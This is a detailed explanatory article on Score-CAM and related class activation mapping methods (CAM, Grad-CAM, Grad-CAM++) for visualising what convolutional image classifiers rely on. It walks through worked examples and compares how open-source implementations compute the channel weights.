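# Score-CAM: weighting feature maps by class score instead of by gradient

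## What is a class activation map, and what gap was Score-CAM meant to fill?

Score-CAM shows which parts of an image support a classifier's score for a class. It outputs a heatmap, a grid of numbers the size of the image, with high values in the regions that support the class. Given a photograph of a dog and a cat, a user can compute one heatmap for "boxer" and another for "tiger cat" and check whether each highlights the right animal. These heatmaps are called class activation maps, or CAMs, and the methods that compute them share one formula.

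Researchers developed these methods for convolutional neural networks. According to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), these networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have largely replaced them since 2021.

### From an image to class probabilities

A convolutional classifier is a stack of layers that turns an image into one score per class. VGG16 is a convenient example because its layout is simple and *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses it as the default network. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG16, which has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Simonyan and Zisserman trained it to sort 224 × 224-pixel colour images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge, a standard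 image-recognition contest.

Each convolutional layer holds a set of small filters. In VGG16, a filter covers 3 × 3 positions in every channel of the layer's input, so a first-layer filter has 27 weights (3 × 3 positions × 3 colour channels). The layer slides each filter across its input. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A high total means the patch under the filter resembles the filter's pattern. The grid of totals is a feature map, which the Score-CAM paper and the course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* call an "activation map". Each filter produces one feature map, so VGG16's first layer, which has 64 filters, produces 64 maps, and its last convolutional layer, which has 512, produces 512. First-layer filters tend to respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as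 eyes or letters.

The network also applies ReLU to the feature maps and shrinks them by pooling. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative value with zero, so $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. VGG16 has five max-pooling steps, each of which keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block, halving the map's width and height. The maps shrink from 224 × 224 to 14 × 14 by the last convolutional layer, and to 7 × 7 after the fifth pooling step.

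The rest of VGG16 has no spatial layout. The network strings the 512 maps of 7 × 7 into a single list of 25,088 numbers and feeds the list to the fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of every input. The first two of these layers have 4,096 outputs each, with a ReLU after each layer. The third has 1,000 outputs, one per class, and these raw outputs are the logits. Writing $S_c$ for the logit of class $c$, the class softmax turns logits into probabilities:

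$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to 1. The probability of "boxer" therefore depends on all 1,000 logits. It can fall when the logit for "bull mastiff" rises, even if the logit for "boxer" doesn't change.

### One formula, several ways to choose the weights

A class activation map uses the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give the usual reason for that choice: deep layers respond to class-specific things such as object parts, and the last convolutional layer is the deepest one that still records where in the image those things are. If $A^k$ is the feature map of channel $k$, the heatmap for a class is

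$$\text{heatmap} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

The channel weight $\alpha_k$ expresses how much channel $k$ matters for the class being explained. The computation multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero. The feature maps are the same for every class, so the class activation maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" differ only because their weights differ.

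For VGG16 the sum is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, and it still has to go over a 224 × 224 image. Upsampling does this, typically by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. Each cell ends up stretched over a square of 16 × 16 pixels, so the smooth blobs of a typical CAM contain no finer detail than the coarse grid did. (The match between cell and square is also loose, since a cell's value depends on a wider region of the image than the square beneath it.)

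Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) observe in their review, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, that most CAM papers differ in how they estimate $\alpha_k$, which layer they take the feature maps from, and how they evaluate the result. The original CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM differ mainly in how they estimate $\alpha_k$.

### The original CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that for one kind of network nobody needs to estimate the weights at all, because the classifier already contains them. The network must end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by a single number, its mean. One linear layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of those means. If $w_k$ is the weight that connects channel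 $k$ to class $c$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map, then, leaving aside a constant bias term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero,

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The second expression only swaps the order of the two sums, but the swap is the whole method. The bracket on the right is a grid with one value per location, and the mean of that grid is the logit. Each cell's value is therefore exactly that location's contribution to the class score, up to the constant $Z$. So the channel weight is $\alpha_k = w_k$, read straight off the classifier. (Zhou and colleagues write a plain sum where the formula above has a mean, which changes the scale of the map and nothing else.)

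As a toy example, suppose a network has just two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The first has a 4 in its top left cell and zeros elsewhere. The second has zeros in its top row and a 2 in each cell of its bottom row. Both have a mean of 1. If the weights for "dog" are 3 and −1, the logit for "dog" is 3 − 1 = 2. The weighted sum of the maps has 12 in the top left cell, 0 in the top right and −2 in both bottom cells, so its mean is 8/4 = 2, which equals the logit. If the weights for "cat" are −1 and 2, the weighted sum of the same maps has −4 in the top left cell, 0 in the top right and 4 in both bottom cells, so the evidence for "cat" is in the bottom row.

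The original method had no ReLU. Wang and colleagues include one when they restate CAM, which makes it consistent with the later methods but means that the map's mean may no longer equal the class score. In the toy case, ReLU sets the two −2s in the map for "dog" to zero, which raises the map's mean from 2 to 3.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the maps cover the objects in an image. They kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region, and compared it with the boxes human annotators had drawn for ImageNet. Their best network, trained only on class labels, had a top-5 localization error of 37.1% on the test set, meaning that for 37.1% of images none of its five guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. AlexNet, an older network trained on the annotators' boxes, had an error of 34.2%. The maps also changed with the class. In one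 photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

VGG16 does not end in the required way, so it has no single weight linking channel $k$ to class $c$ for the method to use. Three fully connected layers, with ReLUs in between, separate its last feature maps from its logits. The first layer connects each of 25,088 inputs to each of 4,096 outputs, so it has about 103 million weights. Each cell of each feature map therefore has 4,096 weights of its own, and its effect on a class also passes through two more layers.

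Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by rebuilding the network. They removed everything after VGGnet's last convolutional layer, added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a linear classifier, and retrained the result on 1.3 million images. Top-1 classification error, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's error rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, and it needed two extra convolutional layers to recover most of the lost accuracy. Arguably the larger problem is that someone who wants to explain a network already in use gets an explanation of a different network.

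Some architectures, such as GoogLeNet, already end in global average pooling, so CAM applies to them without modification. Zhou and colleagues still removed some of GoogLeNet's layers, because its 7 × 7 maps gave poorer bounding boxes than 14 × 14 ones.

### Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

Selvaraju and colleagues found a substitute for the missing weight that exists in any convolutional network: the gradient. The derivative $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the logit changes when one cell of one feature map changes by a very small amount. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, supplies this derivative for all cells at once in a single backward pass. Grad-CAM takes the average over the cells of each map as the channel weight:

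$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

and puts these weights into the common formula. The network needs no change and no retraining. Nor does the score have to be a class logit, since any differentiable output will do, and Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the method to networks that write captions and networks that answer questions about images.

On a network that the original CAM can handle, Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap, up to scale. The logit there is a weighted sum of means, so its derivative with respect to every cell of $A^k$ is $w_k / Z$, and the average of these derivatives is too. In the toy case, the weights for "dog" are 3/4 and −1/4 instead of 3 and −1, but the factor of four disappears when software rescales the heatmap for display. The two methods are not equivalent on VGG16, because its fully connected layers treat each location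 differently. The 196 derivatives for one feature map therefore generally differ, and Grad-CAM averages them into one number.

The ReLU in the common formula also comes from Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the features with a positive influence on the class, and reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the image. When they left the ReLU out, top-1 localization error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%, so the step matters a good deal, at least for drawing boxes. In their main comparison, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG16 had a top-1 localization error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt version. Top-5 error was 46.41% for Grad-CAM and 45.14% for CAM. I would call the two methods about equal on localization, but Grad-CAM didn't change the classifier or its accuracy.

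*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of only the positive derivatives, and computes each cell's weight from higher-order derivatives of the score. It is meant to fix a weakness of the plain average, which gives a small channel weight to a feature map that is active over a small area. Because of this weakness, some dogs can fade from the heatmap when an image contains several, and a single large object may show up only in part. Grad-CAM++ still needs just one backward pass.

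### Where Score-CAM came from

By 2018, users could compute channel weights without gradients only for networks whose final layers had a particular structure. For other convolutional networks, they needed gradients. Wang and colleagues considered gradients an unreliable measure of a channel's importance, so they set out to find weights that required neither gradients nor a special architecture.

Wang and colleagues took their idea for replacing gradient-based weights from older perturbation methods, which change the input and record what happens to the output. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, covered patches of an image one at a time and classified what was left, on the principle that the score for an object drops when the patch hides it. These methods use no derivatives, but they need many runs of the network for one image, and someone has to decide which regions to cover. Score-CAM uses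 the feature maps as masks instead. It masks the image with each map in turn and derives that map's channel weight from the target-class score of the masked image. Wang and colleagues therefore describe it as a bridge between perturbation methods and CAMs.

Haofan Wang, Zifan Wang and six co-authors from Carnegie Mellon University, Texas A&M University and Wuhan University posted *Score-CAM* as a preprint on 3 October 2019. A revised version followed in April 2020, and the paper appeared that year at a workshop on fair, data-efficient and trusted computer vision at CVPR, one of the main conferences in the field. *Score-CAM* claims that weighting channels by forward-pass scores instead of gradients produces heatmaps that are cleaner and more faithful to what the network used.

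## How does Score-CAM compute its heatmap?

*Score-CAM* gives the full computation in Algorithm 1. The user supplies an image, a trained network, the class to explain, a convolutional layer to take feature maps from, and a baseline image. The table follows one 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph through VGG16. Here $X$ is the image as the network receives it, $X_b$ is the baseline image, $S_c(X)$ is the logit of class $c$ for $X$, and $\circ$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

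| Step | Formula | Result for VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the image and store the layer's output | $A^k$ | 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 |
| Enlarge each map to image size | $U^k = \text{Up}(A^k)$ | 512 maps of 224 × 224 |
| Rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 | $H^k = \frac{U^k - \min U^k}{\max U^k - \min U^k}$ | 512 masks of 224 × 224 |
| Multiply the image by each mask | $X \circ H^k$ | 512 images of 3 × 224 × 224 |
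| Run each masked image and keep one logit | $S_c(X \circ H^k)$ | 512 numbers |
| Subtract the baseline image's logit | $C_k = S_c(X \circ H^k) - S_c(X_b)$ | 512 numbers |
| Apply the channel softmax | $\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(C_k)}{\sum_j \exp(C_j)}$ | 512 weights that sum to 1 |
| Sum the original feature maps | $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$ | one grid of 14 × 14 |
| Set negative cells to zero | $\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$ | one grid of 14 × 14 |
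| Enlarge the grid for display | | one heatmap of 224 × 224 |

Algorithm 1 stops at the ReLU. The last row is included because users nearly always look at the enlarged heatmap, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) remark about Grad-CAM in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. After the first pass, the network has to run once for every channel.

### Which layer supplies the feature maps

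Score-CAM first runs an ordinary forward pass and stores the chosen layer's output. Wang and colleagues allow any convolutional layer but prefer the last, because feature extraction ends there. Selvaraju and colleagues had some evidence for this choice from ResNets, a family of much deeper convolutional networks. Grad-CAM became significantly worse at telling classes apart as the researchers moved from deep layers to shallow ones.

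Score-CAM has another reason to use a deep layer, since its feature maps also have to work as masks. A first-layer map that responds to vertical edges has high values along thin lines. Multiplying a photograph of a dog by that map would leave scattered line fragments, which the classifier would probably not score highly for any animal. A last-layer map tends to have high values over one or two regions, each large enough to leave part of the dog visible.

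"The last convolutional layer" can still mean several things in code. In PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks, VGG16's last convolution, the ReLU after it and the final pooling step are separate modules, and a user can take feature maps from any of them. The convolution's output has 14 × 14 cells and includes negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. The table gives the sizes for the ReLU's output, which also has 14 × 14 cells. For VGG, the open-source package pytorch-grad-cam suggests the last module of the convolutional part, which is the pooling step. The maps there have 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels instead of 16 × 16, and the heatmap is coarser.

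### How a feature map becomes a mask

Score-CAM upsamples each feature map to the size of the image, then rescales it by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by its range. The resulting mask is 1 where the map peaks and 0 where it is lowest. After a ReLU, the lowest value is usually already 0, and rescaling then only divides by the peak. Without rescaling, a map with values up to 40 would multiply pixels by as much as 40 and produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Rescaling also removes the difference in strength between channels, because maps that peak at 0.1 and at 40 both leave the image fully visible at their peaks. Score-CAM restores this difference only in the final sum, where it uses the original maps.

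*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), an older perturbation method, generates its masks at random. It fills a small grid with random zeros and ones, enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, shifts it by a random number of pixels and multiplies the image by it. After repeating this thousands of times, it adds up the masks, weighting each by the class score of its masked image. Score-CAM uses enlarged feature maps as masks instead because, as Wang and colleagues reason, each map already marks where its channel responds.

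Score-CAM also involves no randomness, so the same image and network give the same heatmap every time, apart from rounding. RISE's heatmaps can vary between runs because its masks are random. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, with 32,768 new random masks per run. The three heatmaps agreed to within a preset distance for only 389 of the images.

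The drawback is that a masked image's score depends on which region the mask leaves visible, not on what the channel detects there. Suppose one channel responds to fur and another to ears, and both have the same pattern of values over a dog's head. Score-CAM gives them the same mask and therefore the same weight, even if the classifier relies on only one of them. The region is also approximate. After VGG16's thirteen convolutions and the four pooling steps between them, a cell in the last convolutional layer can depend on a 196 × 196 pixel square of the image, but the mask assigns that cell to a soft-edged patch centred on 16 × 16 pixels. Hiding everything else can therefore change the response that produced the mask.

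A mask could also be binary, with each pixel either fully visible or fully hidden. Wang and colleagues first use a binary mask, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, to define the increase of confidence for one input value. This is the change in the output when that value from the real image is put into the baseline. They then argue that a binary mask may not be reasonable for a whole region, and use the rescaled feature map to get a smoother one.

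Petsiuk and colleagues give more concrete reasons for smooth masks. Switching pixels off independently can have adversarial effects, where slight changes in pixel values cause large changes in the score. Sharp edges can also create evidence that was not in the photograph. In their example, a classifier may label an oval region on a plain background "balloon" with high probability.

*Visual explanation of black-box model* (2021) presents a related method, SIDU, which, unlike Score-CAM, applies a threshold to each last-layer feature map. It then upsamples the result, and the interpolation softens the edges, so the final mask has values between 0 and 1, as in Score-CAM. Changing the threshold had almost no effect on SIDU's heatmaps. This suggests that the exact extent of the visible region matters little, at least for SIDU, but the experiment didn't compare soft masks with hard-edged ones.

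Algorithm 1 enlarges the map and then rescales it, while TorchCAM, an open-source library by François-Guillaume Fernandez, rescales first. The order makes only a small difference. With a sixteenfold enlargement, no pixel falls exactly on the centre of a cell, so the enlarged map's highest value can be slightly below the original peak. If one cell in the interior is 1 and all the others are 0, the highest pixel after enlargement is $(31/32)^2 \approx 0.94$. Algorithm 1 then rescales this to 1, while TorchCAM leaves it at 0.94.

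A more serious problem occurs when a feature map has the same value everywhere, which after a ReLU usually means that the channel didn't activate anywhere in the image. The rescaling formula then divides zero by zero, a case Algorithm 1 doesn't handle. One published copy of pytorch-grad-cam's Score-CAM code doesn't handle it either. The division gives NaN ("not a number"), the masked image and its score also become NaN, and the channel softmax spreads the NaN to all 512 weights. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator prevents this. The mask is then all zeros, and an all-zero map adds nothing to the heatmap whatever its weight.

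### What the mask does to the image

The mask multiplies an image that has already been preprocessed. Wang and colleagues scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, then standardise them by subtracting a mean from each colour (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and dividing by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). A pixel whose standardised values are all 0 has the mean colour, a slightly warm grey with red, green and blue values of about 124, 116 and 104 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A black pixel has standardised values of about −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8.

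Partly hidden pixels work the same way. Let $v$ be a pixel's value before standardisation, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation for its colour, and $h$ the mask's value at that pixel. Then

$$h \cdot \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{[\,h v + (1-h)\mu\,] - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The square bracket is a blend of the pixel and the mean colour. Masking the standardised image is therefore the same as fading the photograph towards grey and then standardising it, as Brunke and colleagues set out for RISE. A black pixel turns dark grey where the mask is 0.5 and mid-grey where it is 0. A patch that already has the mean colour looks the same whatever the mask's value. Simonyan and Zisserman originally trained VGG16 on images from which they had only subtracted the mean colour, so zero stands for the mean colour there too.

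Masking the photograph before standardising it makes the hidden areas black instead, and may change the heatmap. Brunke and colleagues tested how much the filling matters for RISE on a ResNet-50, using black, grey, white, the mean colour or a heavily blurred copy of the image. In one photograph, the filling changed how many people the heatmap highlighted. In another, the heatmap highlighted a bird's left wing with one filling and its feet with another. They had excluded images on which repeated runs disagreed, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. Score-CAM uses different masks but hides regions by the same multiplication, so its heatmaps probably also depend somewhat on the filling.

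### From masked images to channel weights

The 512 masked images contain 77 million numbers, or about 308 megabytes at four bytes each. Software therefore sends them through the network in batches, by default 32 at a time in TorchCAM and 16 in pytorch-grad-cam. The batch size doesn't affect the scores as long as the network is in evaluation mode, which TorchCAM switches on automatically. Evaluation mode matters for VGG16 because it turns off dropout, which sets a random half of the outputs of the first two fully connected layers to zero during training. If dropout were still on, the scores and the heatmap would be partly random.

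Each masked image yields 1,000 logits, and Algorithm 1 keeps the one for the target class, although other passages of the paper point to the probability instead. The next step subtracts the baseline image's score:

$$C_k = S_c(X \circ H^k) - S_c(X_b)$$

Wang and colleagues call this difference the channel-wise increase of confidence, or CIC. They set the baseline image to all zeros, which is plain grey after standardisation. CIC is therefore how much the logit rises when the region marked by channel $k$ appears on a grey background. The logit for a plain grey image usually isn't zero, because the network's layers add constants, called biases, to their sums. Subtracting the baseline logit removes this part of the score.

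(Readers who implement the method from the formulas should watch for a slip. In the paper's definition for a single input value, the printed formula multiplies the baseline by the mask, which with an all-zero baseline would always give a change of zero. TorchCAM's documentation has the same slip in its formula for masked images. The paper's channel-wise definition and TorchCAM's code both multiply the image, as they should.)

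Finally, a softmax over the channels turns the 512 differences into weights. Wang and colleagues use it because each masked image goes through the network separately, so the size of its score is unpredictable, and the softmax puts the weights on a fixed scale. They also want the weights to sum to 1, which makes the average weight about 0.002 with 512 channels. Algorithm 1 differs here from the paper's formal definition of Score-CAM, which uses $C_k$ directly as the weight.

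The channel softmax also makes the baseline irrelevant. Write $b$ for the baseline's logit, which is the same for every channel. Then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp\left(S_c(X \circ H^k) - b\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(S_c(X \circ H^j) - b\right)} = \frac{\exp\left(S_c(X \circ H^k)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(S_c(X \circ H^j)\right)}$$

because the factor $e^{-b}$ appears in every term and cancels. Any baseline gives the same weights, so a disagreement between implementations turns out to be harmless. TorchCAM subtracts the logit of the original, unmasked image, a choice that Taimeskhanov and colleagues also allow in their restatement of the method. Pytorch-grad-cam subtracts nothing. Both get the weights that Algorithm 1 would give with a grey baseline. The baseline does matter when $C_k$ itself is the weight, since it then decides which channels have positive weights and which have negative ones.

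### Why the final ReLU usually does nothing

The weighted sum uses the original feature maps, whereas RISE sums its enlarged masks. Because the weights are positive and sum to 1, each cell of the result is a weighted average of that cell's values across the 512 maps. A channel's effect on the heatmap therefore depends on both its weight and the size of its values.

The size of those values is partly arbitrary. Suppose someone doubles the filter weights and bias of one channel in the last convolutional layer and halves all the weights that the next layer applies to that channel. The network's outputs stay the same. The channel's mask and Score-CAM weight also stay the same, because the rescaling removes the factor of two. But the values in its feature map double, so its contribution to the heatmap doubles. In Grad-CAM, the gradient halves as the map doubles, so the contribution doesn't change.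 Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different Score-CAM heatmaps.

Wang and colleagues then apply a ReLU, for the same reason as Selvaraju and colleagues. In Grad-CAM this step can change the result, because the average gradient of a channel can be negative. In Score-CAM it usually has no effect. Every channel-softmax weight is positive because an exponential is always positive, and feature maps taken after a ReLU contain no negative values. The weighted sum therefore can't be negative, which makes the final ReLU redundant, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out.

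The final ReLU does have an effect when the feature maps contain negative values, as they can when VGG16's maps are taken from the last convolution before its ReLU. It also has an effect if $C_k$ itself is the weight, because $C_k$ is negative whenever a masked image scores below the baseline. In the standard setting, though, Score-CAM cannot subtract anything. If showing a region lowers the class score, the corresponding channel still gets a small positive weight, so the region appears as weak support for the class instead of evidence against it.

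### A worked example with two colours

A network small enough to check by hand shows all of these steps at once. Its input is a 2 × 2 image with only a red and a green value per pixel. Reading from the top left to the bottom right, the red values are (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and the green values are (0, 0, 0.5, 1), so the top row is red and the bottom row green. The network has two feature maps, which simply equal the red and the green values. If $R$ is the sum of the red map and $G$ the sum of the green map, the logit is

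$$S = 4 \cdot \min(R, 1) + G$$

Red counts four times as much as green, but only up to a red total of 1. A network can compute this cap with a ReLU, since $\min(R,1) = R - \text{ReLU}(R-1)$. For this image $R$ and $G$ are both 1.5, so the logit is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5.

The feature maps are already the size of the image and range from 0 to 1, so each one can be used directly as a mask. Masking multiplies both colour values of each pixel by the mask's value at that pixel. The red mask turns the red values into (1, 0.25, 0, 0) and all the green values into 0. The 0.25 comes from the half-red pixel, where 0.5 is multiplied by 0.5. The green mask turns all the red values into 0 and the green values into (0, 0, 0.25, 1). The baseline image is all zeros and has a logit of 0.

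| | Red map | Green map |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ in the masked image | 1.25 | 0 |
| $G$ in the masked image | 0 | 1.25 |
| Logit of the masked image | 4 | 1.25 |
| CIC (logit minus baseline) | 4 | 1.25 |
| Exponential of the CIC | 54.60 | 3.49 |
| Channel weight | 0.940 | 0.060 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 58.09, gives weights of 0.940 and 0.060. TorchCAM uses the original image as the baseline, which would make the differences 4 − 5.5 = −1.5 and 1.25 − 5.5 = −4.25. They are still 2.75 apart, so the weights would be the same.

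The weighted sum of the two maps is

$$0.940 \cdot (1,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0) + 0.060 \cdot (0,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 1) = (0.940,\ 0.470,\ 0.030,\ 0.060)$$

All four cells are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. If the software rescales the heatmap to between 0 and 1 for display, the values become (1, 0.48, 0, 0.03). The half-green pixel then appears to have no influence, although its value before rescaling was positive.

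Even if green counted against the class, the ReLU would change nothing. With the logit $4 \cdot \min(R,1) - G$, the green-masked image scores −1.25, and the channel softmax gives weights of 0.995 for red and 0.005 for green. Both weights are positive, so the green pixels still get small positive values in the heatmap. If the CIC were used as the weight instead, the sum would be (4, 2, −0.625, −1.25), and the ReLU would set both green pixels to zero.

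Since the original logit is a simple formula, it is easy to check whether 0.940 and 0.060 are good weights. Taking all the red out of the image lowers the logit from 5.5 to 1.5, a loss of 4. Taking out all the green lowers it to 4, a loss of 1.5. Score-CAM therefore ranks the colours correctly, but it exaggerates the difference: red accounts for 73% of the logit and gets 94% of the weight. (Grad-CAM would give red a weight of zero, because $R$ is above the cap and a small change in it has no effect.)

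Most of the exaggeration comes from the channel softmax. Without it, the CIC values of 4 and 1.25 would give red 76% of the total, close to its true share. The small difference arises because each mask dims the half-bright pixel of its own colour. This lowers green's sum from 1.5 to 1.25. Red's score doesn't change, because a sum of 1.25 is still above the cap. The softmax depends only on the difference between the two CIC values, 2.75, and turns it into a ratio of $e^{2.75}$, or nearly 16 to 1.

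The check gives a different result for single pixels. Deleting the four pixels one at a time lowers the logit by 2, 0, 0.5 and 1. Deleting the half-red pixel, which has the second-highest value in the heatmap, doesn't change the logit because the other red pixel is enough to reach the cap. Showing the pixels one at a time on the blank baseline raises the logit by 4, 2, 0.5 and 1, which puts them in the same order as the heatmap. Score-CAM's weights come from regions shown on their own, and the values within each map follow the strength of the response. In this example, the half-red pixel's value of 0.470 fits what that pixel can contribute by itself, but it would badly mislead someone who read it as the loss from deleting the pixel.

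## Which score becomes the weight: logit, probability or softmax over channels?

Algorithm 1 treats the outputs of the network $f$ as logits and puts them through a softmax over channels, but other passages of *Score-CAM* imply different weights. The notation section defines the output of $f$ as a probability distribution, and the CIC is the difference between two outputs of $f$. Taken literally, these definitions make each channel weight a difference between two probabilities, with no channel softmax. In a passage on normalising the scores, Wang and colleagues recommend "post-softmax" values over "pre-softmax" ones, but they don't specify which softmax they mean.

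For a classifier, "post-softmax" normally means a class probability, and the argument in Score-CAM fits that reading. Score-CAM treats relative values as more reasonable than absolute ones for correcting the unpredictable size of scores from separate forward passes. A class softmax makes the target class's score relative to the other classes in the same pass. A channel softmax compares logits from different passes, so it doesn't remove the unpredictability. If one masked image raises all 1,000 logits by 5, its class probabilities stay the same, but the channel softmax gives its feature map $e^5$, or about 148, times as much weight relative to the others. However, Algorithm 1, the only step-by-step description of the whole computation, clearly uses a channel softmax.

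In the abstracts of both the October 2019 preprint of *Score-CAM* and the workshop paper, Wang and colleagues describe the weight as a feature map's "forward passing score on target class", which could mean a logit or a probability.

### What the software computes

The README of Wang and colleagues' *Score-CAM* repository lists six other implementations, five of which compute the weights in one of three ways. TorchCAM and pytorch-grad-cam follow Algorithm 1. *Source code for tf_keras_vis.scorecam*, from the Keras library tf-keras-vis, uses the class probability itself as the weight, as does InterpretDL, a PaddlePaddle library. Kenta Itakura's MATLAB script, *Explainable AI interpreting the classification using score CAM*, applies a softmax over channels to the class probabilities.

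| Implementation | Score of a masked image | Baseline score it subtracts | Channel softmax | Feature map with one value everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | logit | baseline image's logit | yes | divides zero by zero |
| TorchCAM | logit | unmasked image's logit | yes | adds a tiny constant to the denominator |
| pytorch-grad-cam | logit, unless the user selects another output | none | yes | divides zero by zero in one published copy |
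| Itakura's MATLAB script | probability | unmasked image's probability | yes | relies on MATLAB's `normalize` function |
| tf-keras-vis | probability | none | no | adds a tiny constant to the denominator |
| InterpretDL | probability | none | no | uses the map without rescaling it |

The entries for TorchCAM and pytorch-grad-cam assume that the network outputs logits, as PyTorch's standard pretrained classifiers do. If the network ends in a softmax over classes, both packages receive probabilities and compute the same kind of weight as the MATLAB script. A comment in TorchCAM's code misleadingly describes the scores as softmax probabilities, although the code uses the network's output unchanged.

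The MATLAB script differs from Algorithm 1 in other ways. It sums the rescaled masks instead of the original feature maps, so a channel that peaks at 0.1 counts as much as one that peaks at 40. It masks the photograph before the network's own preprocessing, which makes the hidden areas black instead of grey. It also uses MATLAB's `normalize` function, which rescales each column of the mask separately to run from 0 to 1, so a column at the edge of a dog can be as bright as one through the middle.

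### Why a channel softmax suits logits but not probabilities

Let $p_k$ be the target-class probability of the image masked by feature map $k$. If a channel softmax turns these probabilities into weights, the ratio between two weights is

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = \frac{\exp(p_i)}{\exp(p_j)} = \exp(p_i - p_j) \le e \approx 2.72$$

because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Subtracting a baseline doesn't raise the limit, since the baseline cancels.

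Applying softmax to the probabilities leaves little room to favour the maps that support the class. Suppose 256 of VGG16's 512 masked images make the network certain of the class and the other 256 make it certain of another class. The 256 feature maps that support the class still get only 73% of the total weight. If no masked image gives the class a probability above 5%, the largest weight is at most about 1.05 times the smallest, and the heatmap is almost a plain average of the feature maps, which is the same for every class.

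Logits have no such limit. Two logits that are 10 apart give weights that differ by a factor of about 22,000. If one masked image scores 10 above all 511 others, its feature map gets 98% of the total weight, so the heatmap shows little else. With a lead of 5, the map gets 23%.

The channel weights also depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling all the weights and biases in a classifier's last layer doubles every logit. This keeps the ranking of classes the same for every image but squares the ratio between any two channel weights. Algorithm 1 can therefore produce different heatmaps for two networks that always choose the same class, if one is more confident than the other.

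Probabilities work better as weights without the channel softmax. Channels with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 then get weights in a ratio of 900 to 1, whereas the softmax would reduce that ratio to about 2.5 to 1. Both tf-keras-vis and InterpretDL use probabilities without the softmax.

In tf-keras-vis, though, the limit can return by accident. In the documentation, the library's developers recommend removing a network's final class softmax for every method except Score-CAM. But the Score-CAM code applies its own class softmax to the network's output, so a network that already ends in one gets it twice. With 1,000 classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 into $e/(e+999)$, or about 0.0027, and a probability of 0 into at least $1/(e+999)$, or about 0.0010. The largest possible ratio between two weights is again $e$, so a user who follows the recommendation may get a heatmap close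 to a plain average of the feature maps.

A different problem occurs when the network has only one output, as many yes-or-no classifiers do. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so every channel gets the same weight. That probably explains the GitHub bug report *scorecam seems to be weighting all feature maps equally* (amirro1, 2024). The scores of the masked images varied, but the line that applied the class softmax set every weight to 1.

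### The two-colour example with probabilities

In the two-colour example, the red-masked image has a logit of 4 and the green-masked image a logit of 1.25. To get probabilities, the network needs at least one rival class, so suppose there is one and its logit is always 0. The class softmax then gives

$$p_{\text{red}} = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + 1} = 0.982, \qquad p_{\text{green}} = \frac{e^{1.25}}{e^{1.25} + 1} = 0.777$$

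The blank baseline image has a logit of 0 for both classes, so each class has a probability of 0.5. The table compares the possible weights. Red's share is its weight divided by the sum of both weights.

| Channel weight | Red | Green | Red's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit minus baseline | 4 | 1.25 | 76% |
| Channel softmax of logits (Algorithm 1) | 0.940 | 0.060 | 94% |
| Probability minus baseline (formal definition) | 0.482 | 0.277 | 63% |
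| Probability | 0.982 | 0.777 | 56% |
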